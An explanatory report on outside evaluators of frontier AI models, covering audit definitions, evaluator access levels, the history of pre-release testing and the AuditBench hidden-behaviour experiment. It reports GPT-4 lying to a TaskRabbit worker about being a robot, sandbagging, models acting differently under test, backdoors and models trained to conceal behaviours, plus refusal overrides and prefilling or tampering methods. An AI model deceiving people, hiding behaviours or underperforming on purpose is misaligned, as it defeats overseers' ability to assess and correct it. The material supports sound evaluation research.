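# Third-party evaluators of frontier AI: METR, Redwood Research, their access and their independence

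## What first-, second- and third-party evaluation mean, and who the evaluators are

In third-party evaluation of frontier AI, people outside the companies that develop the most capable AI models test those models and check the developers' safety claims. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta test their models in-house. Outside evaluators rerun some of those tests, devise others, and sometimes read a developer's internal documents to judge whether its conclusions are justified. The best-known evaluators are METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and Transluce, all small groups, along with government institutes in Britain and the United States. Few people outside the industry paid them much attention until September 2026. That month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document in which they promised, among other things, to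 work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

In mid-October Anthropic announced one such arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had started to give a team from METR "employee-like access", and METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it wants to answer publicly for its decisions but cannot publish all the information behind them, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore look at the material and report their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic's conditions are that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

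It is not obvious whom METR is working for here. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* quotes METR's president, Chris Painter, who says the organisation is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being". But Anthropic chose METR and holds the information METR needs. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that the industry's new enthusiasm for evaluators has left open who funds them, how much they may see, and to whom they report. Calling METR a "third party" doesn't answer these questions, because writers on audits use the phrase in at least three senses.

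### The vocabulary of a model test

A frontier model is a general-purpose model close to the best that exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints. An evaluator with access to several checkpoints can work out when a capability appeared.

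Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller set of examples, that changes how a trained model behaves. Evaluators care about it because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to help, and fine-tuning can remove the refusals. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. It can reveal capabilities and risks that the final answer doesn't show.

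A pre-deployment test takes place before the developer releases a model, while the developer can still change it or hold it back. At release, the developer usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's properties and risks and often mentions what outsiders found. Outsiders who want early access to a model typically have to sign a contract, which often includes a non-disclosure agreement that forbids them from revealing specified information.

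### Evaluation and audit

The White House document has "auditor or evaluator", as if little hung on the choice. The two words describe rather different services.

In the simplest kind of evaluation, researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure what the model can do, for example in hacking or biology, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. METR's best-known evaluation measures how long a task an AI system can complete without a human directing each step. The result is a number, and somebody has to decide separately what number is acceptable.

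ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a general vocabulary for testing and certification that two international standards organisations maintain, defines testing as determining a characteristic of an object by following a procedure. It defines an audit as gathering information about an object and establishing how far it fulfils requirements defined beforehand. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a qualified party examining an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. They use "verification" more narrowly, for confirming that one specific claim is true, such as a statement about how much computing power a training run used.

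*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) defines "audit" more strictly and objects to the word's use for many disparate kinds of evaluation. It says an effective external audit must end in a determination, such as a pass or a fail, because otherwise the people who rely on it have nothing to act on. It also says the auditor needs formal access to the system.

Very little work on frontier models meets that description. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside assessments concentrated on what models can do and, increasingly, on what they tend to do, and paid comparatively little attention to how the companies govern risk. They wrote that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist. The obstacles are scientific as well as institutional. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is hard to be sure a result means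 much outside the particular setting of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that results get noisier as testing moves from a single model to a system with tools, and then to several systems acting together. This noise is a bigger problem for an auditor, who has to decide pass or fail, than for an evaluator, who can publish the measurement with its error bars.

### Three definitions of a third party

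ISO/IEC classify assessments by who carries them out and what interest the assessor has in the product. In a first-party assessment, the organisation that provides the product assesses it. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a "user interest" in the product, such as a purchaser inspecting a supplier. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

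For AI, the notes to these definitions matter more than the definitions themselves. Work by an outside body still counts as first-party if that body acts on the provider's behalf and under its control, such as a consultant brought in to do an internal audit. ISO/IEC also warn readers not to confuse the three labels with the parties to a contract, so the label depends on control rather than on the existence of a contract. The vocabulary defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation, and impartiality separately as freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. Its examples of first parties include investors, so on this reading an evaluator with shares in a developer would be doing first-party work, which fits Anthropic's rule about equity.

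ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) makes the same three-way division in looser wording. An organisation conducts a first-party audit itself or has someone conduct it on its behalf. Customers and other interested parties conduct second-party audits. Independent auditing organisations, which for ISO include certifiers and government agencies, conduct third-party audits. The two standards do not quite match, because ISO/IEC give regulators who protect consumers as an example of a second party, while ISO counts statutory and regulatory audits as third-party.

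Scholars who study AI audits gave "second-party" a new meaning. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) defines first-party audits as those done by internal teams, second-party audits as those done by contractors, and third-party audits as those done by independent researchers or entities "with no contractual relationship to the audit target". This scheme leaves out customers and separates second from third parties by whether they have a contract, which ISO/IEC told readers to disregard. The paper's model of a third party is something like ProPublica, the investigative newsroom that analysed a score Northpointe sold for predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Its journalists showed that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones.

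The case of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, shows why a strict definition is useful. The company hired two academics to examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data. The study passed peer review, and pymetrics marketed it as a "third-party audit", although it had funded the work and several of its employees were co-authors. Researchers in the field objected in an open letter. HireVue, a competitor, put its own auditor's final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. A rule that any contract makes an audit second-party is easy to check and hard to fudge. It would have ruled out the pymetrics claim without anyone having to judge the honesty of the academics, who say they published their full methodology and results.

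Third-party audits may not be common. Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed 152 people connected with AI auditing, of whom 56 had taken part in an audit. Sixteen described themselves as second-party auditors, twelve as first-party and eleven as third-party. The sample is small, and respondents could choose more than one role.

Brundage and colleagues start from a different problem. A company has full inside knowledge of its own model, but others need not believe what it says. Outsiders with no conflict of interest are more credible but often can't see enough to assess the risk. To combine inside knowledge with credibility, they propose frontier AI auditing, which they define as third parties rigorously checking whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and judging how the company and its systems measure up to the relevant standards. Both tasks are based on "deep, secure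 access to non-public information". They say auditors should be free of commercial and political influence, and no individual auditor should have a direct financial stake in the company.

However, deep access requires contracts. Brundage and colleagues note that developers typically share non-public information under bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and their own proposal includes non-disclosure agreements and contractual liability for leaks. An auditor who follows their proposal in full will therefore almost certainly fail the test in *Who Audits the Auditors?*.

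Which is better depends on the object. ProPublica could do its work without becoming Northpointe's contractor. With a frontier model, some of the questions that matter most concern the period before release, or models that the developer uses only internally, and an outsider without an agreement cannot reach either. Applied to pre-deployment tests, the no-contract rule would leave the third-party category close to empty. That seems a good reason to prefer the definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* for this purpose, though it gives up the simple check that would have caught pymetrics and puts a judgement about conflicts of interest in its place. One might also notice who wrote it. The paper's long list of authors includes three people from METR, two from Apollo Research and one from Transluce, all of whom work for organisations that a no-contract rule would tend to exclude. (The paper cautions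 that authorship implies neither agreement with every claim nor endorsement by an author's employer.)

Developers use the phrase more loosely than any of these writers. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, never defines a third party. It describes outsiders who check a developer's own evaluations, outsiders who apply their own methods, and specialists who extend the developer's testing capacity by designing assessments for internal use. ISO/IEC would call much of the specialists' work first-party if the developer controls it. The Forum also lists "open-ended" assessments as a type of third-party assessment, but says they may involve the developer's own staff if those staff are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests.

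### One invented case

Suppose a developer hires a consultancy to find out whether a new model would help hackers. The consultancy signs a non-disclosure agreement, gets six weeks with the model before release, and receives a fixed fee. It will publish a report after the developer checks the draft for confidential material.

The facts given so far are not enough to classify the work under the ISO/IEC definitions. If the developer wrote the test plan and can rewrite the findings, the consultancy is in the same position as the hired internal auditor, and the work is first-party. If the consultancy picks its own tests and reaches its own conclusions, the work can be third-party even though the developer pays for it. Companies pay Underwriters Laboratories to certify their products, and buyers still treat the certificate as independent. The developer's right to check the draft could point to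 either classification, depending largely on how the developer used it. If the consultancy also uses the developer's models in its own business, it has a user interest, which would make it a second party.

The consultancy's audit is second-party under the definition in *Who Audits the Auditors?* simply because the consultancy is a contractor. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) applies the same definition to European AI law and gives consulting firms such as the "big four" as an example of second-party auditors.

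Brundage and colleagues would accept the consultancy in principle, since they expect accounting firms and other for-profit companies to do some of this work. They would want it to disclose its financial relationships and have real access to non-public information. They would tolerate a fee from the developer only for modest purposes. Their proposed AI Assurance Levels, a four-step scale for how much trust an audit's conclusions deserve, require funding from another source from the third level up.

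Small changes to the story move the consultancy around:

| What changes | ISO/IEC | *Who Audits the Auditors?* | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer designs the tests and controls the findings | First-party | Second-party | Not independent enough to count |
| The consultancy controls both, and the developer pays | Third-party | Second-party | Third-party at the lower assurance levels |
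| As above, but the consultancy also uses the model in its own business | Second-party | Second-party | A conflict of interest to disclose and manage |
| A foundation pays, and the consultancy still signs a non-disclosure agreement with the developer | Third-party | Not third-party, because a contract exists | Third-party, with no objection to the funding |
| No agreement and no fee: the consultancy tests the public product after release | Third-party | Third-party | A third-party assessment, but no audit, for lack of access |

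The consultancy counts as a third party for everyone only in the last row, where it has no access to the model before public release.

### The evaluators

CNBC describes the outside evaluators as a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits. Their work varies a good deal.

METR, which stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research and is pronounced "meter", is a research nonprofit in the United States. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022 as ARC Evals, the evaluation team of a nonprofit named the Alignment Research Center. The team announced in September 2023 that it would become a separate organisation and took its present name that December. It tests whether AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own, find and exploit security flaws, acquire resources, copy themselves, or speed up AI research. It also looks for behaviour that would undermine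 its tests. Barnes has said, according to Business Standard, that METR struggles to hire enough researchers. People who dispute METR's independence point to its funding and its staff's ties to developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long interest in risks from AI.

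Redwood Research is also a nonprofit, and it works on the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. Much of its research is on what it calls AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model is actively working against the people who run it. It therefore focuses less on testing than METR does. Its expertise is in how an uncooperative model might get around a developer's precautions, which helps it judge whether the developer's claims about those precautions are believable.

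Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend while appearing to cooperate. The Frontier Model Forum credits it with techniques that use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, to detect scheming. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, builds software for examining the behaviour and inner workings of AI systems, including long records of what an AI agent did, which are tedious to read. Anthropic's list of the evaluators it is working with also includes SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a large commercial consultancy similar to the one in the invented case.

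The two government institutes are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both test models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that this testing found safety problems that developers then fixed. They add that collaborations with government institutes are among the few that have tried deeper access, including access to chains of thought and internal documents. But they doubt that governments could do most of the evaluation work, because public agencies have trouble hiring and keeping enough specialists.

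Both institutes could be considered third parties because they neither sell anything to developers nor need their fees. Costanza-Chock and colleagues list NIST among their examples of third-party auditors. ISO would probably agree, though the ISO/IEC definitions leave some doubt because they class central government purchasing bodies as second parties, alongside consumer regulators. The British and American governments both buy AI systems, so a state institute that tests a model may be testing something its own government uses.

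## 2022 to 2024: the first tests, held under non-disclosure agreements

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, before either government institute existed, and released the model the following March. It sought experts in fields including chemistry, nuclear risks, cybersecurity, law and disinformation. It also gave early access to METR, then a team called ARC Evals at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Beth Barnes, the team's founder, told TIME for a March 2024 profile of METR that she left OpenAI partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. She had also been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and felt she could argue for safety more effectively from outside.

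### What ARC Evals tested

ARC Evals wanted to know whether a model could keep itself running and spread without human help. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) named this ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI system has this ability to the extent that it can make money, buy computing power, install itself on new machines, and notice when a plan has failed and try another. Copies of such a system might run for years outside anyone's control, and it would be very hard to put a limit on what they could do.

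A language model on its own only produces text, so ARC Evals connected it to a program, known as scaffolding, that could act on its output. The program sent the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model wrote out its reasoning and named an action. The program carried out the action on a virtual machine, added the result to the model's prompt, and ran the model again to get the next step. A human watched and stepped in when an action would have affected the real world. If the model sent a phishing email, for example, a researcher intercepted it and replied in the victim's place.

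OpenAI described the pre-release test in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). ARC gave the program a cloud server, a little money and an account with a language model service, and tested whether it could earn more money and set up copies of itself. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding traces on the current one. In one episode, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model, prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

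ARC nevertheless found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves. It couldn't fine-tune them, and it never had the final model, which could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems. Both improvements matter for this task. When it launched GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that ARC would still need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the risk.

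ARC Evals ran a similar pilot with Anthropic's Claude in the first half of 2023. Kinniment and colleagues later published results for four agents, each combining a model with a scaffolding program, on twelve tasks. Only one agent used a pre-release version of GPT-4. Two used the version OpenAI deployed in March 2023, and the fourth used Claude v1.3. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, which ranged from finding a password in a file system to fine-tuning a small language model. In a phishing attempt, one agent took more than a hundred actions but researched a different person with the same name as its target and based the email on that person's biography.

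The agent also refused ten times during that run. Each time, a researcher overrode the refusal, typically by replacing a sentence such as "I cannot complete this task" with a promise to make a plan, and let the model continue. This is a crude substitute for fine-tuning. Kinniment and colleagues expected that fine-tuning could produce substantially more competent agents, and warned that their results put no upper limit on the risk from either model. They also didn't think the tests gave much assurance about a next generation of models trained with, for example, a hundred times the effective computing power.

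### Why METR says it audited neither model

METR later said that it should not be regarded as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of it, so METR had no right or duty to share its findings outside the companies. There was no formal expectation that the results would inform the release decision. METR added that it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and quoted OpenAI's list of what was missing.

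ARC's findings on GPT-4 became public only because OpenAI published them. If ARC had found that GPT-4 could copy itself across the internet, OpenAI might well have delayed the release and published the finding. If OpenAI had done neither, ARC would have had to break its non-disclosure agreement to warn anyone else.

Outsiders had good reason to think METR's role was larger than it was. ARC Evals said on its old homepage that it was partnering with Anthropic and OpenAI "to evaluate their AI systems", and that it might one day certify companies. Near the bottom of the page, it said it had not yet completed what it would consider an authoritative evaluation of any model. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) repeatedly called ARC's work an audit, and explained that audits are deeper than evaluations and focus more on risk. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* listed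 ARC's tests among the third-party schemes the company had taken part in. TIME described METR as the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies.

METR said it wrote its clarification to correct the impression that it was overseeing the developers and would raise the alarm if it saw something bad, because it didn't want them to get credit for oversight that wasn't happening. Some of the conditions have since changed. METR published its own reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025 and March 2026, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems.

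### What developers were doing by 2024

Regular testing did not immediately follow the pilots. In May 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed developers' public statements about outside testing before release and used his conclusion as the title of AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. METR seemed to have had no special access to models since the first half of 2023. The only recent example he could find of a developer giving an evaluator pre-release access was Google DeepMind sharing Gemini with the UK institute, and he considered that access minimal.

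| Developer | Outside evaluations of dangerous capabilities before release | Other outside work, and written plans |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Shared Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 1.5 Pro with unnamed groups, apparently including the UK institute, but left the safety training in place and allowed no fine-tuning | Red-teaming of Gemini; a plan to "explore" how to involve independent third parties |
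| OpenAI | Shared GPT-4 with METR; nothing since | Red-teaming of GPT-4; a plan for independent third parties to audit its risk scorecard |
| Anthropic | Shared Claude 2 with METR; nothing since | Red-teaming on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; a mention of external audits among early thoughts about more dangerous models |
| Meta | None found | Red-teaming on the same risks and on explosives |
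| Microsoft | None found | Was building up capacity for outside red-teaming |

AI Lab Watch says Anthropic shared Claude 2, but METR's paper covers only Claude v1.3, so the published Claude results may not come from the pre-release pilot.

Red-teaming is a much lighter exercise than evaluation, so the last column is less encouraging than it looks next to the middle one. Stein-Perlman roughly estimates that a developer asks several specialists to probe a model freely for about ten hours each, whereas an evaluation team brings a set of partly automated tests that took some 10,000 hours to develop. The choice of specialists can also skew red-teaming. OpenAI admitted in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that its way of finding red-teamers probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

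Stein-Perlman worked from public statements, so he could have missed private arrangements, and his first version overlooked the outside tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google paid those testers, gave them several weeks with a February 2024 version of the model, and let them switch off its safety filters. They chose their own methods, and some worked on the tests full-time, but they could see only the model's inputs and outputs.

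OpenAI's record is harder to excuse, because in February 2023 it had said it was important for efforts like its own to submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and had promised to say more later that year. As far as Stein-Perlman could tell, it added only that it had given GPT-4 to METR.

### Why so little testing took place

Anthropic explained in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* that outside testing makes a lot of work for the developer. It says it expected the collaboration with ARC to be straightforward, but ended up giving full-time scientific and engineering help at the expense of its own evaluations. Elicitation, which means getting a model to perform near the limit of its abilities, was part of the difficulty because most people who are good at it work for developers. Auditors also typically withhold some details of their methods from the company to protect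 the integrity of the test. When Anthropic saw ARC's final report, it realised it could have helped ARC find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about ARC's approach.

This can't be the whole explanation. Stein-Perlman granted that deep access or constant support might be hard to provide, but did not see why ordinary access through a programming interface would be. Anthropic said in its own post that giving such access to the Stanford researchers who run HELM, a standard set of model tests, took no significant engineering effort. An unreleased model is probably harder to share. Someone who appears to have taken part in the ARC pilot recalled that Anthropic was overhauling its deployment systems at the time, which made it painful to keep the model running with the right access controls. Both organisations also kept changing their points of contact. These sound more like the problems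 of two fast-growing teams than permanent difficulties of outside testing.

METR was small, with 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME. It said it could not promise thorough evaluations for every leading developer at short notice, and acknowledged that this was annoying for them. It still thought the developers' willingness to share access and information was the bigger bottleneck. Some useful help would have taken METR little time, such as commenting on a draft safety policy, working through a checklist of good practice, or placing one employee inside a developer to observe.

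METR has an interest in this version of events, as Anthropic has in the other. But if METR's size had been the main obstacle, developers would probably have turned to other evaluators. Apollo Research and the UK institute also tested for dangerous capabilities, and Stein-Perlman found little sign that they had access to models before release. Someone from SecureBio, the biosecurity group, wrote at the time that the group would like to run such tests and that arranging them was apparently up to each developer. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, reported that third-party evaluators faced "significant access constraints". So METR's limited capacity explains why it couldn't have tested everything, but does little to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic had no current outside evaluations to report.

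Developers had other reasons to hold back. Sharing a model early raises the risk of leaks about products and release dates, and of embarrassing demonstrations of the model misbehaving. The tests were also immature, and Chris Painter, then METR's policy director, told TIME that "the evals are not ready." That is a decent reason not to make a release depend on a test result, but evaluators need models to develop their tests on, so it is a poor reason to keep them out.

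### Testing without permission

Researchers can test a model without an invitation once it is released to the public. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) described how risky this was. Developers' terms of service forbade users to bypass a model's safeguards or make it produce abusive material, which safety testers have to try. A tester could lose an account without explanation, or in principle face a lawsuit. The paper reported suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, an image generator company, suspended people most often. It repeatedly locked out an artist who had documented what he and a co-author called its "visual plagiarism problem". Because the company gave no refunds, suspensions like these soon cost hundreds of dollars.

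Fear of losing access also affects what people study. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers choose tamer problems, or share their most sensitive findings only with close contacts. (This comes from informal conversations among people who already did such work. Anyone whom the rules had deterred altogether was missing from the sample.)

They propose a safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to punish good-faith researchers. The legal part would commit the developer not to sue under the main American anti-hacking statute or the law against circumventing digital locks, provided researchers reported flaws promptly, kept the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and stayed away from other people's data. The technical part would commit the developer to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and to offer an appeal to those it penalised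 wrongly. The developer could not block research merely because the results might hurt the company.

Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for conventional security research, but they reserved the right to decide what counted as good faith. Longpre and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to justify their conduct in court.

Criminals could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that misuse would remain punishable, because the protection depends on what a person actually did, judged afterwards. This works well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions, because a developer that sees someone extracting weapons instructions has to decide quickly whether to cut them off. Longpre and colleagues concede that telling researchers from criminals is the hard part, and suggest that universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers in advance and take responsibility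 for misuse.

An open letter published alongside the paper asked for the same protections. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) reported over 100 signatories in the first days, and the Federation of American Scientists later counted more than 350. ReadWrite quoted Borhane Blili-Hamelin, who co-wrote the paper, complaining that outsiders who found problems could have an impact only through "gotcha" moments. After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although the scope remained somewhat unclear. Developers had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but almost a year later, according to the Federation, few of them offered concrete protection to good-faith researchers.

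A tester working under a safe harbour needs no bespoke contract or invitation, and can publish once the disclosure period is over. That is far more independence than ARC had in 2023. But Longpre and colleagues limit their proposal to released systems, so it could not have helped anyone assess GPT-4's capabilities before its release. Even after release, a tester often can't tell whether the model declined a request or a separate filter blocked it. Meta's Llama 2 was a partial exception because researchers could download its weights and run it on their own machines, with no account to suspend. For that reason, a large share of the independent work went into Llama models.

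## How much access an evaluation needs: from the 2024 argument over black-box testing to graded levels

GPT-4 and Claude, unlike Llama 2, stayed on their developers' servers. As far as the public knew at the start of 2024, outsiders testing such models could do little more than send inputs and read the outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that an audit done this way would miss serious problems and might mislead people about others.

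Casper and colleagues borrowed their terms from software testing. An evaluator with black-box access can only query the model and study its answers. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect and change everything, including the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes on its way to an answer. Casper and colleagues also coined "outside-the-box" access for information about how the developer built and deployed the model, including source code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

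The main objection to black-box testing in the 2024 argument is that nobody can test every possible input, so evaluators find only the problems they thought to look for. They can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, however many tests they run without that trigger. Evaluators also can't study the model separately from the filters around it. And a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. With white-box access, an evaluator can compute how each small change to an input would alter the output, and use that to work towards a failure step by step.

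Casper and colleagues drew two conclusions. One is that an audit report should state what access the auditors had, since "we found no dangerous capability" means little to a reader who doesn't know what they were able to try. That is hard to argue with. The other, that serious scrutiny requires white-box and outside-the-box access, is more controversial. Google had told the European Union in 2021, while lobbying over the draft AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. (Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which would be among the users of deeper access.)

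*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box testing, though it treats such testing as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. Black-box tests require little from the developer, work on any kind of model, and let the auditor try new cases rather than rely on old records. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. This last claim is harder to defend now that some models behave differently when they detect a test.

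### Which mistakes each kind of access prevents

An evaluation can miss a dangerous capability or overstate one. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) examines the kinds of access with both errors in mind. Its labels differ slightly from those used by Casper and colleagues. It treats fine-tuning, which they class as white-box access, as mostly grey-box, and it counts reading the chain of thought as black-box. It is easier to compare kinds of access by what they let an evaluator do than by these labels.

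**Outputs.** Even plain queries are more useful before release than after. Once a model is public, its safeguards can hide its real abilities, and query limits may leave an evaluator with too little data. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results that did not require access to the weights. OpenAI's model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, whereas the best models refuse over 90%, and it answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly. But outputs cannot show how bad a model's worst behaviour is, because, as *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) explains, the worst behaviour an evaluator finds is only a lower bound.

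A model may fail a test because it can't do the task, because it refused, or because it underperformed on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. The final answer can look the same in all three cases. Evaluators who can read the model's reasoning text, or chain of thought, can often tell which happened, so they are less likely to record a refusal as an inability.

**A version without safety training.** To find out what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals, evaluators ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, or for one with its filters switched off. The filter that normally blocks dangerous biological content was off throughout SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5.

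ARC Evals had to overwrite refusals by hand in 2023 because it could not fine-tune the models. Fine-tuning can also reveal abilities that no prompt has. *Model Tampering Attacks* compared attacks that alter a model's weights or activations with attacks that only vary the input. The success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of input attacks the researchers had held back, and fine-tuning on a few examples gave a conservative estimate of how well a model would resist those held-back attacks. Fine-tuning can therefore partly substitute for testing against jailbreaks nobody has invented yet. It also makes cheating harder, because if a developer had trained a model to fail the particular tasks in a test, a little more training might well restore the ability.

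Access to weights and activations lets an evaluator look for things the model doesn't express, such as an internal representation of lying. Evaluators can also alter the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. According to Charnock and colleagues, backdoors are much easier to find with this access than through queries, even if the evaluator has the full training data.

**Training data.** Information about the training data can help an evaluator tell whether a model scored high only because it had seen the test questions, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. Knowing roughly how much dangerous material got past the developer's data filters also helps an evaluator decide where to look.

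Developers sometimes publish only the results they got with safeguards in place, which makes a model appear safer than it would be after a jailbreak. Evaluators with access to internal documents could spot this from the full reports, and could use transcripts to tell whether a poor score reflects a weak model or a weak test. Developers usually offer much less. In one case, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This was better than nothing, but METR could not check it.

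Brundage and colleagues want auditors' access to include staff interviews and governance records. When a launch is near, staff may skip a review that the written safety procedure describes. An auditor can't learn this from the document alone, but might learn it by interviewing an employee who feels free to answer.

Evaluators need time to fix bugs, rerun failed tests and adapt their tools to a new model. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities. More time also reduces false alarms, because the evaluator can repeat a surprising result before reporting it.

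### A behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs

Logs of a model at work inside the developer can reveal rare behaviour that an evaluator's own tests might miss. Suppose a model deletes files without permission in one run out of every 1,000. An evaluator who does 500 test runs has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of never seeing it happen, and she would need roughly 3,000 runs to bring that below 5%. If the developer lets her search 10,000 logs of its staff using the model, the chance that none of them contains the behaviour is about 0.005% (0.999^10,000).

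The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the model misbehaves as often in tests as in real use. If the rate in tests is only one in 10,000, because the model behaves better there, even 10,000 test runs have a 37% chance of missing the problem. Logs can also fail, because somebody has to notice the deletion among thousands of pages of routine work. An evaluator who recognises only one occurrence in ten also has a 37% chance of missing the problem.

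Grey-box access lets an evaluator measure rare behaviour without repeating a test many times, provided the behaviour comes down to a single word. If a model says "yes" to a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts, the evaluator can ask once and see that "yes" had a probability of 0.1%. This works much less well when a model spends three hours on a task and does something bad in the middle.

### An experiment with hidden behaviours

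All this suggests that evaluators with more access should find more. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, tested part of that claim in *AuditBench* (2026) and got a result that complicated it.

Sheshadri and colleagues started with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained 56 versions of it, each with one of 14 behaviours to hide, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or holding a secret geopolitical loyalty. Half learned the behaviour from sample conversations, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictitious model had shown it. Many of them still disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them again to conceal it. Half were trained on examples of good evasive answers, and the other half were also penalised for disclosing the behaviour.

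The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each combination of target and tools.

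Three of the black-box tools take the target model out of its usual role. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the target's answer. In user persona sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In text completion, the investigator drops the chat format and has the target continue raw text. Each tool had a simple form and a "scaffolded" form, in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts at once.

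| What the investigator had besides chat | Share of runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The three simple black-box tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to make the target more honest (white-box) | 22.3% |

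No white-box tool performed as well as the best three tools. On the versions trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, the five white-box tools together raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the versions trained on conversations. Tools that helped with easy targets often made the investigator perform worse on harder ones.

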